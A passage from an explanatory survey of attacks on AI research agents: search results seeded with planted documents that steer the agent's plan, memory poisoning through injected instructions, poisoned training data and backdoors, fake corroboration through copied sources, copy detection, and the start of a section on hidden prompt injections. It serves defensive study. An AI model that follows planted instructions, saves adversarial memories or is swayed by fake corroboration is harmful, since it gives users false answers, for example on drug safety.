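Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, tested an attack that also influences which questions the agent asks. They used gpt-researcher, an open-source agent that splits a question into subtasks, searches for each and condenses the results into short "learnings". The agent uses these learnings to generate new questions and write the final report. The models tested were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, all since superseded.

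In this attack, up to five documents build one argument, with later documents citing the conclusions of earlier ones. For a question about commercial nuclear fusion, the documents claimed that mainstream magnetic fusion had failed and that "sonofusion" was taking its place. The agent created a subtask on sonofusion, whose searches were likely to return more of the planted documents. In the marrowleaf example, an attacker could use the "Harlow score" in the same way.

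To separate the plan's influence from the evidence's, Pan and colleagues took the lists of subtasks from runs with one planted document and from runs with five. They then reran each list with either one or five planted documents competing for places in the search results. The scores below come from PRISM, their measure of contamination.

| Subtasks taken from a run with | One document in the search pool | Five documents in the search pool |
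|---|---|---|
| One planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

When the plan came from a run with one document, adding four more to the search pool did not change the score, presumably because few of the agent's queries were about the documents' subject. The more heavily influenced plan raised the score even with only one document in the pool.

#### What the score measures

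PRISM starts from 30 claims that a language model extracts from the report. The model assigns each claim c a type and judges whether it matches a planted claim:

PRISM = Σ infected(c) · w(c) / Σ w(c)

Here infected(c) is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the weight w(c) depends on the claim's type. Factual claims have a weight of 4, recommendations 5, evaluations 6, causal explanations 7 and framing claims 8. A framing claim gives the reader a way to see the whole topic, as in "solar technology is undergoing a paradigm shift". Suppose a report contains 20 factual and 10 framing claims, for a total weight of 160. Five planted framing claims give a score of 40/160, or 25%, while five planted factual claims give 12.5%.

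The weights reflect the researchers' view of what influences readers most, and nobody has checked them against real readers. Five planted documents produced an average score of 26.4% over 25 questions. This score doesn't measure the share of the report that is false or the share of attacks that succeeded, so it isn't comparable with Zhu and colleagues' adoption rates.

#### From framing to fact

Pan and colleagues also varied the number of research rounds, using three planted documents. With more rounds, the planted material moved from framing claims into factual ones. For a report on solar cells, a shallow run produced the claim that the collapse of perovskite, a promising cell material, had redirected investment towards films made of biological proteins. A deeper run produced the claim that perovskite modules had lost over 40% of their efficiency in eight months of desert sunlight, citing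 only "recent long-term field tests". A reader might recognise the first claim as an opinion about where the field is heading, but the second looks like a measurement and has no named source to check.

The overall score stayed between 13% and 16% at every depth, but the number of planted claims could still have grown, because a factual claim has half the weight of a framing claim. In the main experiment, three documents gave an average score of about 24%, calculated from the results by topic. This differs from the depth results by more than they differ from each other, so the study provides little evidence on whether more rounds make the attack stronger or weaker overall. There is better evidence that the attack changes form, though the quoted passages are chosen examples.

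#### Returning to the original question

Pan and colleagues' defence, *Root Query Anchoring*, repeats the user's original question whenever the agent creates subtasks or extracts learnings. On a subset of ten questions, it cut the average score from 38.5% to 18.3%. A rating of report quality rose from 0.50 to 0.62, perhaps because reports that stay on topic rate higher. The score also fell on two other frameworks, from 7.5% to 4.0% on Perplexica and from 15.9% to 6.6% on DeerFlow, but results varied widely between questions.

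Anchoring counters drift, so it might stop an agent from spending its searches on the Harlow score. It would be less effective against a page titled "Is marrowleaf safe with warfarin?", because that page directly addresses the user's question. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still get documents into the evidence by matching them closely to the original question.

### Memory that outlasts the conversation

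Many assistants also have a long-term memory, which stores information from one conversation for use in others. In *memory poisoning*, an adversary plants an entry in this memory. For the attack to succeed, the software must save the entry and recall it for a later request, and the model must act on it.

Early attacks required conditions that are hard to meet. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues point out in *Hidden in Memory* (2026) that AgentPoison (2024) assumed direct access to the stored material, and that MINJA (Dong and colleagues, 2025) took several exchanges with the agent. The Zombie Agents attack worked through malicious web pages, but it had to get the same text stored hundreds of times. Torres, Shrestha and Misra argue in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) that a memory system that removes duplicates would defeat it.

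#### Writing, recalling and using an entry

Pulipaka and colleagues made an assistant save a false memory about its user, such as a preference for a certain brand, using only text in one document that the user gives to the assistant. The text works as an instruction, so this is a prompt injection, but the stored entry can look like an ordinary fact about the user.

When the assistant managed its own memory, the attack planted false preferences and beliefs in 99.8% of tests on GPT-5.5 and 64.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a separate program chose what to save, the rates were lower, at 75.0% and 13.6%. Entries meant to change how an agent acts, such as where it uploads files, were harder to plant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5% of them when it managed its own memory.

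Recall depends on the memory's design. Some systems search for entries that resemble the new request, some have another model select them, and some put every entry into every prompt. In the main test, a model selected the entries, and it recalled planted preferences for 90–95% of related requests but only 3–8% of unrelated ones. Such a system would probably ignore a false note that the user trusts marrowleaf when the user asks about train times, but recall it when they ask about a sleep remedy.

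When an entry about a preference was retrieved for a related request, it influenced the conversation in 42–85% of cases, depending on the model. For entries about actions, the range was 60–89%. (The paper's introduction calls the second range a retrieval rate, but the results show that it is the rate of use after retrieval.) Across all three steps, the attack succeeded for 41.0–73.9% of related requests with preferences and 3.0–66.0% with actions.

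The researchers also reproduced 24 of 25 attacks on the live web versions of both ChatGPT and Claude. They had selected attacks that already worked, so the result shows that the problem exists in real products but doesn't measure how common it is. An instruction not to save memories from outside documents helped in some cases more than others. One optimised version of the instruction cut the rate of planted preferences on Kimi-K2.6 to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the defence raised it back to 64.6%.

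#### How long an entry lasts

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one instruction in a single tool result, such as an email the agent reads, and then had the agent continue with ordinary tasks. Every session began with a fresh prompt, so the instruction could reach later sessions only through memory. They compared five open-source memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model. The first three columns of figures below come from tests with related tasks and a planted text optimised for each system. The last column comes from a harder test with more varied tasks and about 50 ordinary conversations already in memory.

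| Memory system | What it stores | Instruction written to memory | Recalled in later sessions | Followed in later sessions | Followed when memory was already full of ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Letta | Layers, including a core memory | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Memora | Facts linked to past episodes | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 5.3% |
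| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Graphiti | A graph of relations | 100% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 1.5% |

A system can store an instruction and still rarely recall it. In one Graphiti run with unoptimised planted text, the database held the exact text, but the facts it returned omitted the instruction. Mem0 often lost the instruction earlier, while extracting facts. *MemPoison* (2026) treats this kind of selective extraction as the main obstacle for planted text and presents an attack designed to overcome it.

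Yang and colleagues describe two ways an entry can outlast its session. In persistence, the original entry stays in the store. In propagation, the agent recalls the instruction, follows it and saves a record of what it did. This second entry carries the same idea, so deleting only the first would not be enough. In 63% of the A-MEM sessions that recalled planted content in the optimised test, at least some of that content came from such later entries. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries together may make the instruction look like an established requirement.

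The last column qualifies the high figures. Ordinary memories compete for recall just as ordinary web pages do, so someone who has used an assistant for months may be much less exposed than a new user. But a low rate per session can add up. With Memora, the agent followed the instruction in at least one later session in 45% of these runs.

Memory also involves a trade-off between usefulness and security. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit. When Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026) turned off persistent memory writes in *Agent-Fence*, successful attacks through retrieved documents and the agent's planning fell by up to 35%. They ran most of their tests on Qwen2.5-32B, an older model.

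Yang and colleagues planted instructions, and Pulipaka and colleagues planted mostly preferences and instructions. A false claim about the world might persist without any instruction. For example, an agent that wrongly concludes that marrowleaf is safe with warfarin could save the conclusion as its own finding and start from it next time. Neither study measured how often this happens.

### Poisoned training data

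Developers train models on text from the web, so an adversary can also try to influence a model before it reads any document for a user. Research on this kind of poisoning covers two effects. In a *backdoor* attack, the model learns to behave in a certain way when a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in the prompt, and otherwise behaves normally. In an attack on a factual belief, the model learns a false answer to an ordinary question, without a trigger.

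In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor stayed nearly constant across this range. Earlier studies had assumed that an adversary must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

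A similar number of pages may not be enough to teach a large model that marrowleaf is safe, because true statements on the same subject in the training data can counteract the false ones. An adversary planting a trigger can avoid this problem by choosing a phrase that hardly occurs in ordinary text, so the model sees few examples that teach it anything else about the phrase.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, studied factual beliefs directly. They continued the training of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, all small by current standards, on statements about 52 well-established subjects. Some statements were true and the rest gave a plausible false answer, for example that the atomic number of gold is 78 (it is 79). To track a belief inside the model, they compared the probabilities of the two answers:

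ΔLL = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

The model prefers the correct answer when ΔLL is positive and the false one when it is negative.

When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% false, the rate was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. (The abstract gives a rate of over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100% false, which doesn't match the detailed results.) Unclear answers didn't become more common, so the models mostly switched from correct answers to false ones. Their preferences tended to shift suddenly after long stretches of barely moving. When all the statements were false, a shift was visible after roughly 100,000 tokens of training.

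These percentages are shares of a small corpus that contained only statements about the chosen subjects. A real training update would mix those statements with far more text, which could weaken the effect. But the seller of an obscure supplement may have written most of the web's text about it, so a large share of the statements on that subject could be false. The experiment tested only established facts, so it doesn't show which of these matters more. Beliefs about common, concrete facts also shifted more than beliefs about specialised ones, so obscurity doesn't necessarily make a belief easier to change.

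A false belief learned in training could also make an agent more likely to believe planted documents. Schlichtkrull's test suggested that background knowledge helps a model reject some false health claims. A model that had learned the seller's claim in training would lack that help when judging the seller's page.

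## How copies pass for independent sources

An agent that doubts the seller's page on marrowleaf can look for a second source. If two clinics each followed their own patients and saw no bleeding, their agreement is *corroboration*, because they gathered their information separately. The seller can create *fake corroboration* by putting the same claim on several websites and presenting them as separate sources.

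### The arithmetic of corroboration

Bayes' rule gives the weight that each report deserves:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A report's *likelihood ratio* (LR) is the probability that the report would appear if the claim were true divided by the probability that it would appear if the claim were false. The ratios multiply only if the reports are independent, meaning that among true claims, and also among false ones, the appearance of one report doesn't make another more likely.

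Suppose the agent starts with a 1% probability that marrowleaf is safe with warfarin, or prior odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that an honest source would publish a favourable report with probability 0.5 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false. Each such report then has a likelihood ratio of 5.

| What the agent has found | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
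| One honest report | 5 | 5% |
| Three independent honest reports | 125 | 56% |
| Three copies of one honest report | 5 | 5% |
| Any number of pages from a seller who would publish them anyway | 1 | 1% |
| Three reports, with a 1% chance that such a seller wrote them all | 12 | 11% |
| Three reports, with a 10% chance that such a seller wrote them all | 2.1 | 2% |

A reprint adds no evidence because, once the original exists, a newspaper is about as likely to reprint it whether it is true or false. An agent that mistakes three copies for three independent reports gives the claim a 56% probability of being true when it should give it 5%. The seller's own pages also add no evidence. The seller would publish them whether or not the claim is true, so the probability of finding them is 1 in both cases and the likelihood ratio is 1.

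The last two rows matter most in practice, because an agent rarely knows who wrote what it reads. If there is a 1% chance that a single seller is behind all three reports, the probability of seeing them is 0.99 × 0.5³ + 0.01 ≈ 0.134 if the claim is true and 0.99 × 0.1³ + 0.01 ≈ 0.011 if it is false. The combined ratio falls from 125 to about 12. With a 10% chance, the three reports together are weaker evidence than one report from a source known to be honest.

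Dependence can also be partial. Two journal articles may describe the same trial but report different outcomes, so the second adds information but shouldn't be counted as another trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that under the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing clinical evidence, reviewers should link all reports of one study while keeping the useful information from each. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) tests how language models handle partial overlap, using four levels of dependence at which the researchers can calculate the correct probability exactly.

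### Copying in ordinary news

Honest outlets often copy one another, which makes fake corroboration much harder to spot. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017–2019 for near-identical text in different outlets and found a match for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and would have missed many matching articles. The matches formed 12,243 *copy chains*, groups of reports that repeat one original. Most chains had two outlets, but 165 had between 11 and 50.

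The researchers also labelled 150 matching pairs by origin. An AI assistant drafted the labels, and two of the researchers checked some of them without seeing the drafts. In 52 pairs both outlets carried the same news-agency story, in 40 they had the same owner, and in 22 they had licensed the same material. Eight pairs repeated a press release and one came from an aggregator. The remaining 27 were false matches, caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages.

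So an agent can't treat repeated text as a sign of an attack. Press releases are probably the easiest of these routes for a seller to use, though they made up only 8 of the 123 real matches.

### How models respond to copies

Metales and colleagues tested whether language models count copies as confirmations. They invented people and news outlets so that no model could already know the answers. They showed each model one-sentence reports, such as one giving a person's city of birth, and asked it to answer True or False as a fact-checker. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

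| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Ten copies, ten outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 0% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 62% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 61% | 100% | 0% |

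The second column of figures should match the first, by the arithmetic above. For Llama 3.2 and phi4, the two columns differed widely. When phi4 could also answer "Unsure", it chose that answer for 68% of the claims after one report and 4% after three copies, so the effect doesn't depend on forcing the model to choose. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the correct response, and its rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after one report, so copies could raise its figure only slightly.

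The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. The figures therefore measure how easily reports sway a model, and a fact-checker with search tools might do better. All four models are small or superseded. Prior knowledge gave some protection here too. When phi4 saw three copies of each lie, it accepted 24% of the lies that contradicted a known fact.

Llama 3.2 responded to the number of outlet names, since it accepted nothing when all three copies came from one outlet. phi4 responded to both names and repetition. An adversary can supply either, because website names cost little. Each site that the seller runs under a separate name is a *Sybil identity*, one of several seemingly separate identities that one party controls.

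More copies did not always make a claim more likely to be accepted. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, though Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such drop. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop for phi4, which still accepted 93% of claims when the researchers hid three copies among seven unrelated reports. Some of phi4's answers to the ten-copy prompts reached the length limit before giving a verdict, but excluding them only raises its acceptance rate from 50% to 61%. Perhaps ten identical sentences look suspicious.

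An adversary can reword the copies to make them look less suspicious. Gemini 2.5 Pro mildly resisted identical copies of a lie but accepted every lie that came in three different wordings. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* cites a similar result from GroupQA (Naphade, 2026), in which paraphrased repetition could persuade a model more than distinct supporting documents did.

#### Telling a model that the reports share a source

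The right-hand column of the table shows the results when a note identified the reports as reprints of one wire story. The note had no effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4. It had a weak effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash with three copies but a strong effect with ten, reducing the acceptance rate to 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim.

That last result was an overcorrection. The note should have made the three reports count as one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of claims backed by a single report. It also rejected every true claim that came with the note, so the note evidently acted as a warning. Metales and colleagues also tried a plain table of *provenance* (where each document came from), which listed the same wire-story number for all three reports and gave no instruction. With the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1% of the lies, Gemini 2.5 Flash 49%, Llama 3.2 42% and phi4 88%.

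An attacker could also use a note about shared origin to discredit real corroboration. When the researchers labelled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 36%. The marrowleaf seller might likewise claim falsely that both hospital reports describe the same patient. The test doesn't show that this would work, because the note was in the prompt rather than a retrieved page. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* cites a much weaker effect of this kind, in which statements about sources reduced the influence of documents that were not copies by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, lowering the odds by at most about 11%.

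Models can also recognise that documents share an origin but fail to take it into account. In the medical tests in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, models gave too much credit to several reports of the same trial even though they could identify the reports as related. Zhu and colleagues found a similar failure in agents whose models had classified the planted documents as false when asked to check them.

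### Repetition against authority

A reading agent often has to choose between conflicting sources, and one might hope that a strong source would outweigh a weak one that repeats itself. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this on 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from older families such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Each model saw two tables that disagreed about a detail of a fictional person, product or place, and had to pick one value. The researchers measured how far naming the sources changed the choice:

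source preference = Pr(answer A | sources named) − Pr(answer A | no sources named)

When each source appeared once, the models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media and strengthened the social media side in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in source preference | Which side the models then preferred |
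|---|---|---|
| In two tables, from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| In two tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| In one table that named two users | 6.2 points | Government |

A second user might provide independent evidence, but a second copy of the same user's table adds no information. The models responded strongly to the copy and barely to the second user. Most of the apparent deference to a majority in the top row is therefore a response to seeing the same text twice.

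Llama 3.2 was tested in both studies, with different results. Repetition by one social media user swayed it in this test, but it accepted none of the lies that one outlet repeated three times in Metales and colleagues' test. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. Repeated text may have a slight influence on a model that must choose between two equally plausible values, but that influence may be too weak to make the model call an unsupported claim true. An agent that finds conflicting pages faces a task more like choosing between values, although it can also reason at length and search again, which these models could not do.

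Instructing the models to judge credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore their original preference. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, a small model, to give the same answer to a prompt with a repeated table as it had given without the repetition. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points when government sources were set against social media, although the training data included neither type of source. Such training teaches a model to discount repeated text, which is easier than teaching it to recognise when two similar reports are independent.

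### How many planted documents it takes

If models count reports, an adversary should gain by publishing more of them. The evidence on this is mixed.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, planted fake articles to attack a system that forecasts events from the news. The system searched 17.4 million news articles, rated the results for relevance and summarised up to ten of them. It then made five forecasts and reported the median. It ran on small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A language model wrote all the fake articles, each from a different angle, such as a breaking report, an exclusive or an expert roundtable, so together they looked like separate coverage.

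Lu and Zhang looked at yes-or-no questions to which the system had originally given a probability below 50%, and counted how many forecasts rose above 50% when the articles supported "yes". Five articles raised the forecast probability that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%. Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of documents when they measured how often deep-research agents adopted a false conclusion.

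| Planted documents per question | Forecasts flipped | False claim adopted, open-source agents | False claim adopted, Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 54.7% | 27% |
| 2 | not reported | 59.5% | not reported |
| 3 | 70% | 61.0% | 54% |
| 4 | not tested | 60.3% | 50–56% |
| 5 | 74% | 58.3% | 50–56% |
| 10 | 89% | not tested | not tested |

The forecasting curve rises throughout, the curve for the open-source agents is nearly flat, and Gemini's doubles and then levels off.

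#### How much of the forecasting curve is persuasion

Some forecasts would have flipped without the planted articles. Running the same forecaster twice with different random seeds flipped 12% of forecasts. Five balanced articles on the topic, used as a placebo, moved 30% of eligible forecasts above the 50% line. The slant of the five planted articles therefore accounts for about 44 of the 74 percentage points. The placebo may also have been slanted, since the sample article on Tether describes a reserve shortfall of nearly $1 billion.

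Lu and Zhang report the placebo only for five articles, so it isn't clear how much of the rise from 56% to 89% comes from the articles' content. These small models tended to give higher probabilities when they had more documents of any kind. Without planted articles, their average forecast was 20% when retrieval returned nothing and 46% when it returned three to five documents. But five articles that argued for "no" lowered the forecasts, so the content did matter.

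Planting more articles also makes the search more likely to find at least one. The search returned a given planted article 84% of the time. Even if it always returned a single planted article, the flip rate would be only about 0.56 / 0.84 ≈ 67%, so better retrieval can't account for all of the rise. Planted articles also raise the flip rate by crowding out real ones. The forecasts moved furthest, by 39 points, when at least three quarters of the documents the system kept were planted.

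#### Why the curves differ

Planted articles crowding out honest coverage may explain much of the difference from the open-source agents. The forecasting questions concerned real events, and some of the news coverage contradicted the planted articles, so each extra one shifted the balance. Few honest pages would contradict Zhu and colleagues' invented findings, so the second planted document had little opposing evidence left to outweigh.

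The two studies also measure different things. A forecast can rise a little with each article until it crosses 50%, while a report either adopts a claim or doesn't. All the documents for one of Zhu and colleagues' tasks also came from a single outline and repeated the same figures. An agent that condenses its reading into notes may have merged these documents into one finding, which would be the right way to treat copies.

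The curve is probably flat because some tasks were easy to attack and others hard, and a hard task stayed hard however many documents supported the false conclusion. If each document had a separate 54.7% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed in 1 − 0.453⁵ ≈ 98% of runs, but the actual figure was 58.3%. The flat curve doesn't mean that one document had already persuaded the agents wherever it could reach them.

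Gemini's curve is harder to interpret. Gemini may have overlooked a single planted local file among everything it found online. Or it may have read the file but required a second source before accepting the claim, which would fit its strong response to the authority of the named institution. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of which files Gemini read. Neither study compared several copies with several separate-looking documents, so neither shows whether the agents would have noticed that the documents weren't independent.

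The number of pages probably matters most when there is opposition, as there was for Luo and colleagues' three promotional pages, which ordinary pages outnumbered. Two hospital reports and a laboratory study count against marrowleaf, so its seller would probably gain from publishing more pages.

### Detecting copies

Models respond weakly to notes that documents share an origin, which suggests using separate software to find and remove the copies before the model reads anything.

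#### Matching the text

The standard method cuts each article into overlapping runs of words and measures how many runs two articles share. Metales and colleagues used runs of five words and linked two articles when their *Jaccard similarity* was at least 0.6. This is the number of runs the articles share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. MinHash estimates this figure quickly enough to make searching a large collection practical.

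The method finds ordinary reprints. When the researchers edited 200 articles as a newspaper might edit agency copy, removing the credit and first line and cutting the last 30%, the method still linked 92% of them to their originals. But when phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrote the 200 articles in new words, it linked none of the 600 rewrites, so a seller with any of these models can defeat it.

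#### Looking for new names and figures

A rewrite usually keeps the names and numbers of the original, while a reporter who covers the event separately tends to bring new ones. Metales and colleagues therefore measured how much of a later report r was missing from an earlier report o:

novelty(r | o) = (items in r that are not in o) / (all items in r)

The items are names, dates, amounts and quotations. Suppose the seller's page and a second page on marrowleaf each contain ten items and have eight in common. The second page's novelty is then 0.2, and the test treats anything below 0.4 as a copy.

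The test caught 91% of phi4's plain rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs that two of the researchers had agreed were independent reports of the same event. When the researchers told phi4 to add a few invented details, the test still caught 74%. It did much worse on articles that journalists adapted from a shared source, flagging only 11 of 63 (17%), because journalists usually add their own names and figures. Text matching worked better on those articles because some keep long passages of the original.

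With the embeddings that retrievers use, two independent reports of one event score nearly as high for similarity as an article and its rewrite, so comparing the articles' meaning was of limited use. TF-IDF, a much older method that compares articles by their distinctive words, separated the rewrites from the 100 independent pairs about as well as the novelty test did.

The novelty test doesn't measure whether a report agrees with the one it resembles. A hospital's rebuttal of the marrowleaf trial might mention the same drug, dose and number of patients and add little else. The test could then class the rebuttal as a copy of the page it refutes, and a system that shows only the earliest report would drop the rebuttal.

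#### Shared errors

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than general similarity. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009) explain why in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* with a comparison to teachers, who look at the wrong answers of two pupils they suspect of copying, since many pupils will get the same questions right. Similarly, two accurate booksellers will list the same authors for the same books without either having copied.

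Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) turned the idea into a calculation in *Integrating Conflicting Data*. In their example, five sources list where five researchers work. Only source 1 is right about all five researchers, and sources 4 and 5 have copied from source 3.

| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all correct) | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
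| 2 | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
| 3 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| 4 (copies 3) | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| 5 (copies 3, with a change) | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |

A majority vote goes wrong on Dewitt, Carey and Halevy, because the copies triple the weight of source 3's errors. To find the copiers, suppose that an independent source is wrong with probability ε, that each question has n possible false answers, and that a copier copies any given answer with probability c. Each comparison between two sources then has a likelihood ratio for copying against independence:

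- The sources share a true answer: 1 + cε / (1 − ε)
- The sources share a false answer: 1 − c + cn / ε
- The sources give different answers: 1 − c

With ε = 0.2, n = 10 and c = 0.8, the ratio is 1.2 for a shared true answer, 40.2 for a shared false one and 0.2 for answers that differ. A shared false answer is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared true one because two independent sources would seldom pick the same wrong answer out of ten. Sources 3 and 4 share two true answers and three false ones, so their combined ratio is 1.2² × 40.2³, or about 94,000 to 1 in favour of copying. Sources 1 and 2 share three true answers and differ on two, so their combined ratio is 1.2³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.07, which is evidence that they are independent.

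Without sources 4 and 5, the vote is right about everyone except Carey, for whom the three remaining sources give three different answers. Source 1 is the most accurate about the other people, so giving accurate sources more weight settles Carey's case too.

The calculation requires knowing which answers are false, which the vote was supposed to establish. Dong and colleagues' algorithm therefore estimates the true answers, uses them to find likely copiers, gives the copiers' votes less weight, and repeats the process. It still counts those votes in part because a copier may have found some of its answers independently.

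*Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) gives an example in which two pairs of sources each agree on four state capitals. One pair's answers are all true, and the paper's copy-detection method gives a 79% probability that those sources are independent. The other pair shares false answers, and its probability of independence is 0.004%.

This method would be harder for reading agents to apply because it was built for databases, in which each source answers many of the same questions. An agent researching marrowleaf may find five pages that share little except the disputed claim. Small shared details could still help. If pages from three supposedly separate clinics misspell the same investigator's name, they probably had one author. But an adversary who knows the method can have a language model vary such details.

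Berti-Equille and colleagues also note that a source may copy only part of its content, or copy late, after the original has changed. On matters of opinion, they add, two reviewers may agree because they have the same tastes. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that sources can share errors without copying one another, for example because they extract information from documents with similar software rules.

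### Showing the model one report per chain

Metales and colleagues tested whether removing copies protects a model that keeps learning from the news. A second model, the judge, sees only the earliest report from each chain of copies and decides which claims the first model may train on. In the most realistic test, they inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both the text-matching and novelty detectors on them. The table shows how many claims the judge accepted.

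| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| Lies in reprinted articles | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lies in reworded articles | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lies in reworded articles with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Lies from two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

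The result for reprinted articles is partly circular, because the researchers had used the same text-matching detector to find those chains. The results for reworded articles don't have this problem and show large gains, but they rest on only 20 sets of rewrites, all by phi4. The judge read only the outlet's name and the inserted sentence, so the test shows how the detectors performed on real articles but not how a model would judge the full articles.

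Removing copies lowered the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by 2.4 points and the share that Llama 3.2 accepted by about 10. Repetition had led Llama 3.2 to accept true claims as well as lies, so removing copies reduced both. In an earlier simulation that also included the Gemini models, removing verbatim copies cut the share of copied lies accepted from 63% to 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 75% to 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash improved least because it usually accepted the one report that remained.

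Replacing the judge with a rule that counts sources worked badly. When the simulation accepted any claim with three reports, it let in every copied lie and only a quarter of the true claims. Requiring two separate chains still let in 57% of copied lies. The detector recognises each lightly edited copy with probability 0.92, so the chance that it misses at least one of ten copies, and takes it for a second source, is 1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57. An adversary can therefore raise the chance of success by sending more copies. The rule also rejects true news that only one outlet has reported.

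That calculation assumes that the detector misses each copy independently, which turned out to be too pessimistic for phi4's rewrites. The novelty test missed 6% of them. If the misses had been independent, at least one copy would have gotten past the test in 46% of the ten-copy networks, but that happened in only 15%. The misses evidently clustered in a minority of original articles that were hard to match however phi4 reworded them.

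Copies mattered much less once a lie had passed the judge. A learner trained on every copy absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people, and one trained on each claim only once absorbed 83%. At least for this small model, whether a claim was admitted mattered far more than how often it appeared.

### Sources that agree without copying

Removing copies had almost no effect on the attack in the bottom row of the table, in which two outlets agree on a lie and each writes its own story. Neither story is a copy, so the detectors correctly keep both. The two stories persuaded phi4 about as often as one story with ten reprints did. The rule that required two chains accepted 99% of these lies.

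The marrowleaf seller could do this by publishing pages for two fake clinics, each with its own patients, doctors and dates. The pages would share no wording and few names, and they would contain different errors. They would still provide no evidence, because the seller would have published both whether or not their claims were true. But the seller can keep any sign of who published the pages, and why, out of the text.

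Metales and colleagues suggest looking at the evidence journalists use, such as who owns each outlet, which agency it credits and when each story appeared. Two clinics whose websites have the same owner and went online in the same week would deserve suspicion. But ownership records can be incomplete, and a patient adversary can spread publication over months.

Sources can also agree on something false without any plan to deceive. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* points out that three AI agents that share a model family, a document collection or an upstream tool may provide much less independent information than three separate sources would. A deep-research agent can create this problem for itself by sending out three subagents that each find the seller's page. The lead agent then receives three differently worded reports that marrowleaf is safe, all based on that one page.

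## Instructions hidden in documents

An agent would weigh the marrowleaf seller's invented trial against two hospital reports of bleeding. The seller could prevent this by hiding an instruction on its page for AI assistants to leave out the hospital reports. If the agent obeys, the reports won't affect its answer, however convincing they are.

### Why a model obeys a document

A reading agent's language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the fetched pages as one sequence of tokens. Software usually puts labels between these parts, but the labels are tokens too. The model has learned a tendency to treat the text after one label as instructions and the text after another as material to read, but nothing forces it to do so. Training also teaches the model to follow instructions, and *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and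 colleagues, 2024) suggests that this can make it sensitive to anything that looks like a user's instruction, wherever it appears.

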